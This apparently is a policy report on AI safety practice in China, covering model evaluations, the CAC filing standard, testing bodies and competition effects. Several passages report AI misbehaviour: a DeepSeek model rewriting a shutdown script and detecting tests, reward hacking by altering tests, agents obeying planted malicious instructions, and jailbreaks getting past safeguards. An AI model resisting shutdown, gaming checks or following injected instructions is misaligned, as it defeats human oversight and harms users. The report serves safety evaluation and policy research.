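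The DeepSeek model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas tested. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It was also considerably safer than its predecessor. However, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards.

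The results depended heavily on guardrails, the extra protections a provider can put around a model. Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. In a test of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of detecting the test.

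Guardrails also complicate the American government's tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's training), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

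CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without the filters that DeepSeek can add to its own service. That is a fair test for a company that downloads the model, but it may overstate the danger to someone using DeepSeek's app. Concordia AI found that guardrails improved the later model's score by at most 47 points. The same improvement for R1-0528 would have closed about half of the 86-point gap, but this is a rough estimate because the two tests use different scales.

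CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese regulator may require behavior that CAISI counts as a defect, so the same training can raise a model's safety score in one country and lower it in the other.

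Both testers have an interest in the outcome, since CAISI belongs to a government competing with China and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI. Even so, they agree that DeepSeek's models are easy to manipulate once the outer protections are gone. CAISI's results are out of date because DeepSeek and Moonshot have both replaced the models it tested.

### Safety work inside Chinese companies

ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin and Seed, the division that trains its models. The new department is headed by Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of the work TechNode describes in *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Better data can make a model safer, but the department may have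 few people who look for dangerous abilities in models.

Little is publicly known about how many people at these companies work on safety. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams. Alibaba divides the work between the team that trains Qwen and a company-wide security team. By contrast, the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company can have a safety team that is small or that cannot delay a release.

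DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the reviewers graded it, but on 3 December 2026 it released a summary of one. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes how DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each area. L1 models are less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. L2 models match or beat that model but fall short of the best closed models, and L3 models match or beat the best closed ones. If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it tests the model without its service guardrails. In the two higher tiers, an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, must also approve the release of the weights.

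These tiers depend on what DeepSeek's rivals have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 46 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 58 and a new DeepSeek model scores 50. The DeepSeek model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 52, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although nobody has made it safer.

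The rule makes sense if only the most dangerous release matters, as in Polborn's model. But in a crowded field, it lets the least cautious developer set DeepSeek's threshold. This is the clearest way crowding could reduce scrutiny under any Chinese developer's published policy.

Several other companies took precautions in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for its Hy4 model. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship.

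*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. Unlike publishing a system card, this may drive away customers, such as security companies that want a model to find flaws in their own software. Tencent and Moonshot both took that risk even though customers could switch to close substitutes, which would not be expected in a simple race to the bottom.

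DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might learn to alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter described DeepSeek's methods for reducing this. The August version of its model still sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment. Competition should encourage this work, because reward hacking harms customers directly and they will eventually notice it.

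The time between releases limits how much outside testing can achieve. The names of DeepSeek's two V4 Pro versions contain the dates 24 April and 13 August, which are 111 days apart. Concordia AI published its assessment of the August version 105 days after 13 August, and by then DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash. An assessment that takes this long can help improve the next model, but most customers will have chosen the current one without it.

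Tencent moved faster, launching Hy4 on 4 November, 68 days after its preview (Tencent, 2026). In its launch statement, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days", so customers who used the model immediately could not yet read about its risks.

### Does crowding explain the gap?

The institute gives failing scores to two companies outside China, xAI and Mistral. xAI gets an F even though fewer companies lead in the United States than in China, and Mistral comes last even though it has few European rivals. These results are evidence against the idea that having many competitors makes developers careless. Anthropic and xAI operate in the same country and sell to many of the same customers, so the number of competitors cannot explain the large gap between their scores. The priorities of their founders and managers are a more likely explanation.

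These examples do not rule out that crowding affects safety. Mistral may have few rivals in Europe, but its customers can also choose American closed models or Chinese open-weight ones. The same applies to xAI. Developers in China, Europe and the United States compete partly in one world market, so the number of developers in a country is a poor measure of the competitive pressure on each of them.

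The sample is also tiny, with only three Chinese companies and five American ones. Of the 56 ways to pick three companies from these eight, three give a total score as low as the actual Chinese total or lower. If nationality made no difference, a result this bad for the Chinese companies would occur about 5 per cent of the time. This suggests a difference between the countries, but even a real difference could have causes other than the number of rivals, because Chinese and American developers differ in several other ways.

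Differences in disclosure probably explain much of the measured gap. For example, if DeepSeek's new policy earned it a C- for its framework, the same grade as Meta, its overall score would rise from 0.47 to roughly 0.7, the minimum for a D-, but its existing models would be no safer. The policy may affect future models, though Liu notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

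The law affects what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Even xAI, which gets a failing grade overall, gets better grades than all three Chinese companies for risk assessment and safety frameworks. A legal duty may have pushed a reluctant xAI to publish something. But Mistral had no framework despite Europe's stricter rules, so such rules do not guarantee one.

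Chinese developers also have to pass safety tests set by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of these tests covers content that the Communist Party considers unsafe. A developer can spend a great deal on passing them without scoring much higher on an index that emphasises catastrophic risk. Relative to its size, it could spend as much on safety overall as an American rival while spending far less on preventing weapons misuse or loss of control.

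A shortage of computing power is a plausible reason for weak testing. Finding the worst a model can do may take thousands of runs with different tools and instructions, all on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. But the shortage cannot explain the whole gap. A whistleblower policy requires no chips, yet American developers still lead on governance by about 1.4 points. xAI has enormous data centres but received only a D- for risk assessment.

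Chinese developers also trail the frontier by several months. A developer whose model is weaker than those already on sale has less reason to search for unknown dangers, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the leaders' in every area. This may justify running fewer tests on a particular model, but it does not explain why safety frameworks came so late. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when its models were far weaker than the DeepSeek models of 2026. DeepSeek published its own more than three years later, a delay many times longer than its technical lag.

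Even if these explanations account for part of the gap, crowding may explain some of the rest. The strongest argument for it is that developers who are nearly level risk falling behind if they wait, but recent American behaviour does not fit that argument well. Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in October that the Armstrong model would predict almost no precautions. Yet Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to allow more time for safety work, according to Liu, and OpenAI has paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards.

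Gan's model could explain this, since a single close rival would respond to a slowdown by slowing down too. If so, having few leaders helps even when they are very close. But Thorbecke notes that both companies are also under pressure from employees who worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful. That pressure might have caused the same delays in a more crowded market. Competition has also made the American leaders less cautious, some of which now make their promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

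Crowding does not seem to be the main cause of low disclosure in China. The number of developers hardly changed during 2026, so it cannot explain why Tencent and DeepSeek both published much more at the end of the year than they had before. Companies may have published more to show that they were prepared for regulation. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

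Rivals may also have copied one another. Now that Tencent has published 81 pages on its model, a bank comparing it with a company that has published nothing has a reason to ask that company why. A crowded market could speed up imitation because buyers have more companies to compare. Imitation would improve the published documents first, and would improve safety only if somebody checked that the documents were accurate.

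### Data that could separate the causes

To measure the effect of crowding, researchers would need to know what each developer did before each major release. The most useful records would show how much computing power and staff time the developer spent on safety, how many days passed between the end of training and release, and whether a safety team delayed or stopped the release. Researchers would also need the results of identical tests in Chinese and English, with and without guardrails. Developers already hold most of this information, and a government could collect it confidentially.

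Researchers would then need a measure of competition that changes over time within a country. They could count the developers whose models score within a few points of each other on a common test, because that number changes whenever a developer releases a strong model. In China, it rose when Xiaomi arrived in the spring and fell when Moonshot pulled ahead in July.

Such events let researchers compare developers exposed to a new rival with less exposed ones, before and after the rival arrives. StepFun, for example, supplies phone makers and is less threatened by a new chatbot than DeepSeek is. Suppose that testing time falls from 30 days to 20 at the exposed companies after a rival arrives, and from 30 days to 26 at the others. New regulations or better testing software could explain the 4-day fall common to both groups. The further 6-day fall at the exposed companies would be an estimate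 of the effect of competition, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Because few Chinese developers are insulated from the others, researchers would have to study many releases before they could trust the estimate.

A comparison inside one company would avoid more of these problems. ByteDance leads the market in video generation but is one of several close competitors in language models. Both products have the same management, the same regulator and access to the same supply of chips. If ByteDance consistently shortened its tests of language models when a rival was about to release one, but didn't shorten its tests of video models while it had a comfortable lead, neither Chinese law nor a national shortage of computing power could easily explain the difference. Because the two kinds of model can do different kinds of harm, comparing planned with actual testing time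 for each product would be more useful than comparing the total days spent on each.

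## What must a developer do before offering a model in China?

Before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer must complete *filing* (*bei'an*), in which the CAC, the internet regulator, vets the service. An app that calls a model somebody else has already filed needs only *registration* (*dengji*), a lighter procedure. The legal basis for both is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

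### Which services need approval

The duty to file covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, for instance to join a protest. A general chatbot easily fits that description. The duty also applies to developers who sell access through a programming interface instead of a chat window, because the national standard for filing counts both as services.

Qian explains that companies can use unfiled models internally, for research that never reaches the public, and for services overseas. A specialised service for a single business client does not appear in the records either. These gaps limit what filing can do about the worst accidents, because a Chinese developer can train a powerful new system and use it to work on its own software for months before it has to file anything.

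Companies must also complete *algorithm filing*, an older and separate procedure, for systems such as search engines and recommendation feeds. For example, if a product combines a generative model with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, the company files the model with the provincial office of the CAC and the two algorithms with the central CAC (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *China Trends and Developments*, 2026).

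Yin and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, add that the CAC is more cautious about products that rely on foreign online services, which often lack controls on prohibited content. This caution gives a Chinese company building an app a good reason to choose a domestic model, so the rules shift demand towards the dozen developers competing at home.

### From training data to filing number

A start-up in Shanghai that wants to offer its own text chatbot faces the tests in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard better known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, administers the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

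Long before it applies, the start-up has to check its training data. It must sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the start-up must not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample the data again, filter all of it, and obtain consent for any personal information it contains.

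A list of 31 risks defines what counts as illegal or unhealthy. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Another twelve are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical advice.

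The start-up must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly. It needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing whenever China comes up.

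| What the start-up checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96 per cent free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of all data | at least 98 per cent free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90 per cent free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90 per cent free of the listed risks |
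| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5 per cent |

The 90 per cent threshold applies to what the model writes before any outer filter removes or changes it. A developer therefore has to train the model to avoid forbidden content and cannot rely on a filter alone. This may help explain why American government testers found official Chinese narratives even in the output of DeepSeek models run without filters.

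The start-up then writes up its self-assessment. Under the previous rules, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for security and for legal affairs had to sign the report. The 2025 standard has no clause about signatures.

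The start-up submits its documents to the CAC's Shanghai office. Besides checking test scores, reviewers can use the standard's other methods: reading the records of rejected data, typing questions into the service and interviewing the staff who monitor it. Once the national CAC has completed the filing, it adds the service to a public list. The start-up must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product page.

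If the start-up had instead built a tutoring app that called Alibaba's Qwen over the internet, it would only have needed to register. Local offices handle registration without involving the national body, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

### How demanding are the tests?

A pass rate of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The questions are chosen to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer. But the rate is an average over all 31 risks, and the standard sets no minimum for any single risk. If the start-up's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the required 50 about separatism, those make up 2.5 per cent of the test. A model could fail all of them, along with every question on three other risks of the same weight, and still score about 90 per cent.

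The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 forbidden questions includes only the minimum of 20 on one risk, a model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96 per cent of the bank. A good average could therefore hide a serious fault on risks that officials care less about, though they are unlikely to approve a chatbot that promotes separatism, whatever its average.

Developers also write their own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require a separate set that the model has never seen. A model trained on the questions will tend to do better on them than on new ones. Monthly updates reduce this problem if the new questions are really different from the old ones.

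The pass rates and minimum sizes of the question banks are the same as in the 2024 document, although models improved greatly between that document and the standard. The standard is stricter in other ways. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as images and video. Developers must regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The standard also adds rules for models that run on a phone or other device.

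The 2025 standard loosened some of the 2024 document's requirements. Developers previously had to act against a user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, but each company can now choose the number. The list of 31 risks was binding and is now an appendix "for reference". Developers no longer have to assess the security of their chip supply. The 2025 standard also omits the requirement that companies using somebody else's foundation model choose one already on file.

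GB/T 45654 is formally a "recommended" national standard, according to its sales listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). In practice, developers have a reason to follow it when they file, because otherwise they have to persuade the CAC by other means. In a note to its English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid releases in Chinese AI.

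Several competing developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the 2025 standard, but ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot did not. Companies know better than officials which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in thresholds that their models already meet. The pass rates did not change, which suits these companies, although TC260 may have kept them simply because provincial offices were used to them.

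### What happens when the model changes

According to Qian, review takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for the deployment of someone else's. Developers usually release a new version every four to six weeks. If each update needed a new filing, they would release one to five more versions, or have to hold them back, before officials finished reviewing the first.

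The system avoids this by treating all versions of a model as one entry. Officials originally meant to track updates through a related procedure, the filing of "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate text, images or sound. But Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updating their models, all in 2022 and 2023.

The developer checks later versions itself. Under GB/T 45654, it must repeat its safety assessment after every "important" update and keep the records, but the standard does not define "important". Z.ai could plausibly have called GLM-5.3 minor because it had the same design as GLM-5.2, or important because it was much better at coding. A developer with ten close rivals has a reason to call such an update minor, since it then doesn't have to repeat the assessment.

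A company can also file early with a modest model and improve it afterwards. This makes the wait less of a burden, but the model the public is using two years later may have little in common with the one officials examined.

### Does filing keep small companies out?

The number of filed services has more than tripled since the end of 2024. The table combines CAC totals from China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert. The December 2024 totals come from subtracting the year's additions, and the April 2026 totals come from adding the 72 filings and 49 registrations in Digital Policy Alert's notice for March and April.

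| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The filing requirement has evidently not stopped hundreds of companies, most of them small or specialised, from entering the market. These totals exclude any companies that gave up or never tried.

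No public figure exists for the cost of filing, but the standard allows a rough estimate for the imaginary start-up in Shanghai. The start-up must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions by hand, which would take one person a little under five weeks at two minutes each. If filtering costs 0.1 yuan per million tokens, the invented figure used earlier for an output filter, filtering 10 trillion tokens of training data would cost 1 million yuan. Legal work, training the people who label data, and fixing a model that fails would cost extra.

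Local governments may pay back much of this cost. Qian reports that dozens of cities offer one-off rewards of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Filing could be profitable for a small company in a city with a large enough reward.

The delay may cost more than the tests. A start-up that spends 1 million yuan a month on salaries and rent will spend 2 to 5 million during the review, when it cannot earn anything from the Chinese public. A company such as Alibaba has other income and can keep its existing chatbot open while it works on the next version. Filing therefore favours developers already in the market, even though everyone takes the same tests.

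A small company can avoid most of this by registering an app that calls a model another developer has already filed. It then doesn't train its own model, so it becomes a customer of the leading developers instead of another competitor. If filing discourages anyone, it is probably companies that can barely afford to train a model and can't absorb a delay. Xiaomi and Meituan have both entered the market, which suggests that filing does not deter large companies from other industries.

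### A floor under the competition

Filing sets a minimum standard that every developer serving the Chinese public has to meet, so they all bear the cost of the work on forbidden content. Without it, a developer could save money by skipping that work, and its rivals might feel they had to follow. An unfiled service might gain users for a while, but this would increase its risk, since Yin and colleagues note that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users.

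In Gan's race model, developers give up far less by waiting when a rule delays them all equally, because none of them loses its place. Filing works this way for a developer's first release in China, but not for updates, internal use or sales abroad, where much of the race happens.

Review times also vary somewhat. A developer that passes in two months gains three months on one that needs five. In Gan's contest, that head start would improve its odds against the slower rival by about 25 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to want quick reviews, and provinces that compete for AI companies may be willing to provide them.

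The minimum requirements do little to encourage developers to exceed them. A service whose model scored 99 per cent and one whose model scored 91 per cent both display a filing number, so customers cannot tell which scored higher. The requirements are also the same for almost every service. A DeepSeek model that can find flaws in other people's software has to meet the same pass rates as a chatbot for civil engineers. One exception is AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person. Yin and colleagues report that companion services now need a separate security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

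A model probably still meets the minimum standard for political content even after many changes, because users and officials notice forbidden answers quickly and the developer knows it. A model's growing ability to help a hacker is much harder to notice, so the lack of a new review matters more for that risk.

### Where severe risks appear

The 31 risks listed in GB/T 45654 do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Some dangerous answers could still fall under a broader heading. For example, instructions for making a toxin might count as endangering national security or someone's health, so a developer could include questions about toxins and a reviewer could ask them. But a developer could meet every minimum in the standard without asking any questions about toxins.

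The standard's cybersecurity rules mainly protect the model from attackers. Developers must watch for malicious inputs, check for backdoors and fix weaknesses in their software. They don't have to test whether the model can attack someone else's network, deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

The 2024 document told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass rate for any of these risks, so a company could comply by saying that it was paying attention. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

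Other binding rules have not filled the gap. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for AI developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

The severe risks appear instead in guidance, above all in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released it on 14 September under the CAC's direction. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also covers AI that makes cyberattacks easier for unskilled people, agents that begin an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal, and the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than humans can follow.

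Biological weapons have been in the guidance for longer. Both earlier versions of the framework, from 2024 and 2025, listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons as a risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The regulator's concern seems to be growing, since it had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to a September 2026 headline in AI Safety in China.

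The framework's account of disabled shutdown scripts closely matches what DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes did in Concordia AI's assessment, but none of the tests in the filing standard would have detected this behaviour.

Guidance can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from users. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. A developer that expects such rules may prepare for them early, particularly if it depends on the CAC's goodwill. But a rival that ignores the framework can still file its model, so the guidance does not yet set a minimum that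 every developer must meet.

Officials acknowledge that the existing tests have gaps. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said there was an urgent need for regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. The current standard has required developers to check their models for backdoors since November 2025. If specialists are not yet testing for backdoors regularly, that requirement may have little effect in practice.

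TC260 could fairly easily extend filing to some severe risks by adding weapons to the list of 31 risks and requiring at least 50 questions about them, as it already does for each kind of discrimination. Those questions would test whether a model gives a stranger instructions for making a toxin. But to find out whether an agent can break into a company's network, testers have to let it try on a simulated one. Such a test needs computing power, specialist staff and a fresh run whenever the model becomes much more capable, and filing currently provides for none of these.

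## Who tests Chinese models, and do rival tests lower the standard?

The filing standard does not require tests for the most severe risks, so these tests come mostly from other bodies, and developers can usually decide how much notice to take of them. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

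### Who runs the tests and who pays

CAICT, a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has run safety tests since April 2024. It recruits participants through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT is also the alliance's secretariat, according to the cybersecurity news site Secrss, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own Intern models and tests other developers' models. It doesn't need those developers' consent, because it can download open-weight models and use closed ones over the internet.

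University researchers also test models. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models that interpret images, using original questions meant to prevent cheating. The team, led from the University of Hong Kong, included safety among its four criteria and found that strong performance and strong safety often did not go together. Public grants fund much academic testing, but companies contribute too. *M3-SafetyBench* (杨, 程 and colleagues) acknowledges a research fund backed by Ant Group, a payments company that also trains models.

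| Tester | Who pays | Do developers volunteer? | Do results name the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT and AIIA | The state; accounts of the tests mention no fee | Yes, in the 2026 round | Rarely for individual models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly the state | No | Yes |
| Universities | Public grants, sometimes company money | No | Usually |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses that buy its research | No | Yes |
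| Yongxin Zhicheng | Probably the developers it advises | Some do | Yes, in its public reports |

In promotional material from 2025, the Chinese cybersecurity company Yongxin Zhicheng advertises reports on named models such as Qwen and ChatGPT, and offers to help developers fix the faults it finds. Concordia AI's risk monitor and the Future of Life Institute's index also name companies. Beijing opened another testing centre in March 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

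### What CAICT found in coding models

In 2025 CAICT tested the safety of 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. CAICT published the full results in November. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they showed that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

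Testers without expert knowledge who asked for attack code in ordinary language got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In 9.5 per cent of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced tricks to bypass their safeguards. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.

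CAICT did not say which two models were high-risk. All three developers had at least two models in the test, so any one of them could have made both. A bank choosing between Qwen and GLM would learn that coding models in general need careful supervision, but not whether Qwen or GLM is safer.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests covered coding models, AI smartphones and agents, among other products. A developer that expected a bad result could choose not to register.

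Version 2.0 of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, released in February 2026, also added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its official list of risks. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, according to AI Safety in China. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

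### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its risk framework with Concordia AI. Under the framework, a *red line* marks an intolerable outcome, and a developer should suspend development or release of any model that crosses one. A *yellow line* is an early warning. If a model crosses one, its developer should add protections and restrict the model's use. Models below both lines are in a green zone and need only routine monitoring.

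Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models against these lines. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow ones.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research that escapes human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
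| Self-replication | Most were green; some reasoning models were yellow |
| Deception | Most were green; some reasoning models were yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most were yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

The next version covered many more of China's competing developers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, eight of them from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. They found that newer reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion, and that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1 to 5 per cent of their additional training data was misleading.

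This version did not update the results for biological and chemical weapons, although the laboratory had been least certain about those. Neither version's list included the laboratory's own models.

The finding on cyberattacks is now out of date. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model from February. GLM-5.2 also helped with all ten tasks in which testers asked it to develop a way to exploit a software flaw.

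### What a crowded field adds to a test

If a developer's model answers 20 of 100 dangerous questions, the developer can argue that the questions are unfair or that a useful model has to answer some of them. This is much harder to argue if eleven similar models answer only five each. The comparison is more informative when models are closely matched, because differences in ability are less likely to explain differences in safety.

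CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack an agent built on the model. The model also seemed to resist new attacks better than the other open-weight models in the comparison. These results make it hard for another Chinese developer to claim that an open-weight model of this quality has to be easy to hijack.

Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's faults. ChinAI reported that Ant Group, working with CAICT, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. R1 is a competitor's best-known product, but Ant may have had other motives for testing it.

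This kind of publicity requires names, so competitors cannot advertise against a model whose rating CAICT keeps anonymous. Developers could still reveal their own ratings, assuming CAICT tells them. If those with good ratings did so, buyers would become suspicious of the rest, which would give developers with average ratings a reason to reveal theirs too, until only the worst stayed silent. But developers have less reason to disclose when one company makes many of the models. Alibaba made nine of the 15 in the coding test, so advertising one good rating would lead buyers to ask about the other eight.

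### Choosing the test and training for it

Near parity also makes it easier for a developer to find a test it wins. CAISI gave several models two software engineering tests, one public and one private.

| Share of test cases passed (per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

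Z.ai could advertise the first result and DeepSeek the second, although both differences are within the margin of error. The ranking of the two American models also reverses, by differences too large to be noise alone. Companies in a less crowded market can therefore also choose tests that favor them.

The table also shows how public tests can mislead. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. As with the Intelligence Index, training on public questions could explain the difference between the public and private results. The tasks could also explain it, since models fix faults in existing software on the public test and rewrite a program in another language on the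 private one.

The risk with safety tests is that a developer will publish only its best result. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can miss a dangerous ability but never report one that isn't there. If an AI model's danger exceeds a threshold by d, and tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit above the threshold, the probability that they miss the crossing is e^(−rd). When rd = 1, this is 37 per cent.

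Suppose that three independent testers each have a 37 per cent chance of missing the danger. If all three publish, the danger stays unknown only if they all miss it, which has a probability of 0.37³, or 5 per cent. If the developer can hide bad results, it needs only one tester to miss the danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent. The same three testers can therefore make the public much better informed or help a dangerous model look safe, depending on who controls publication.

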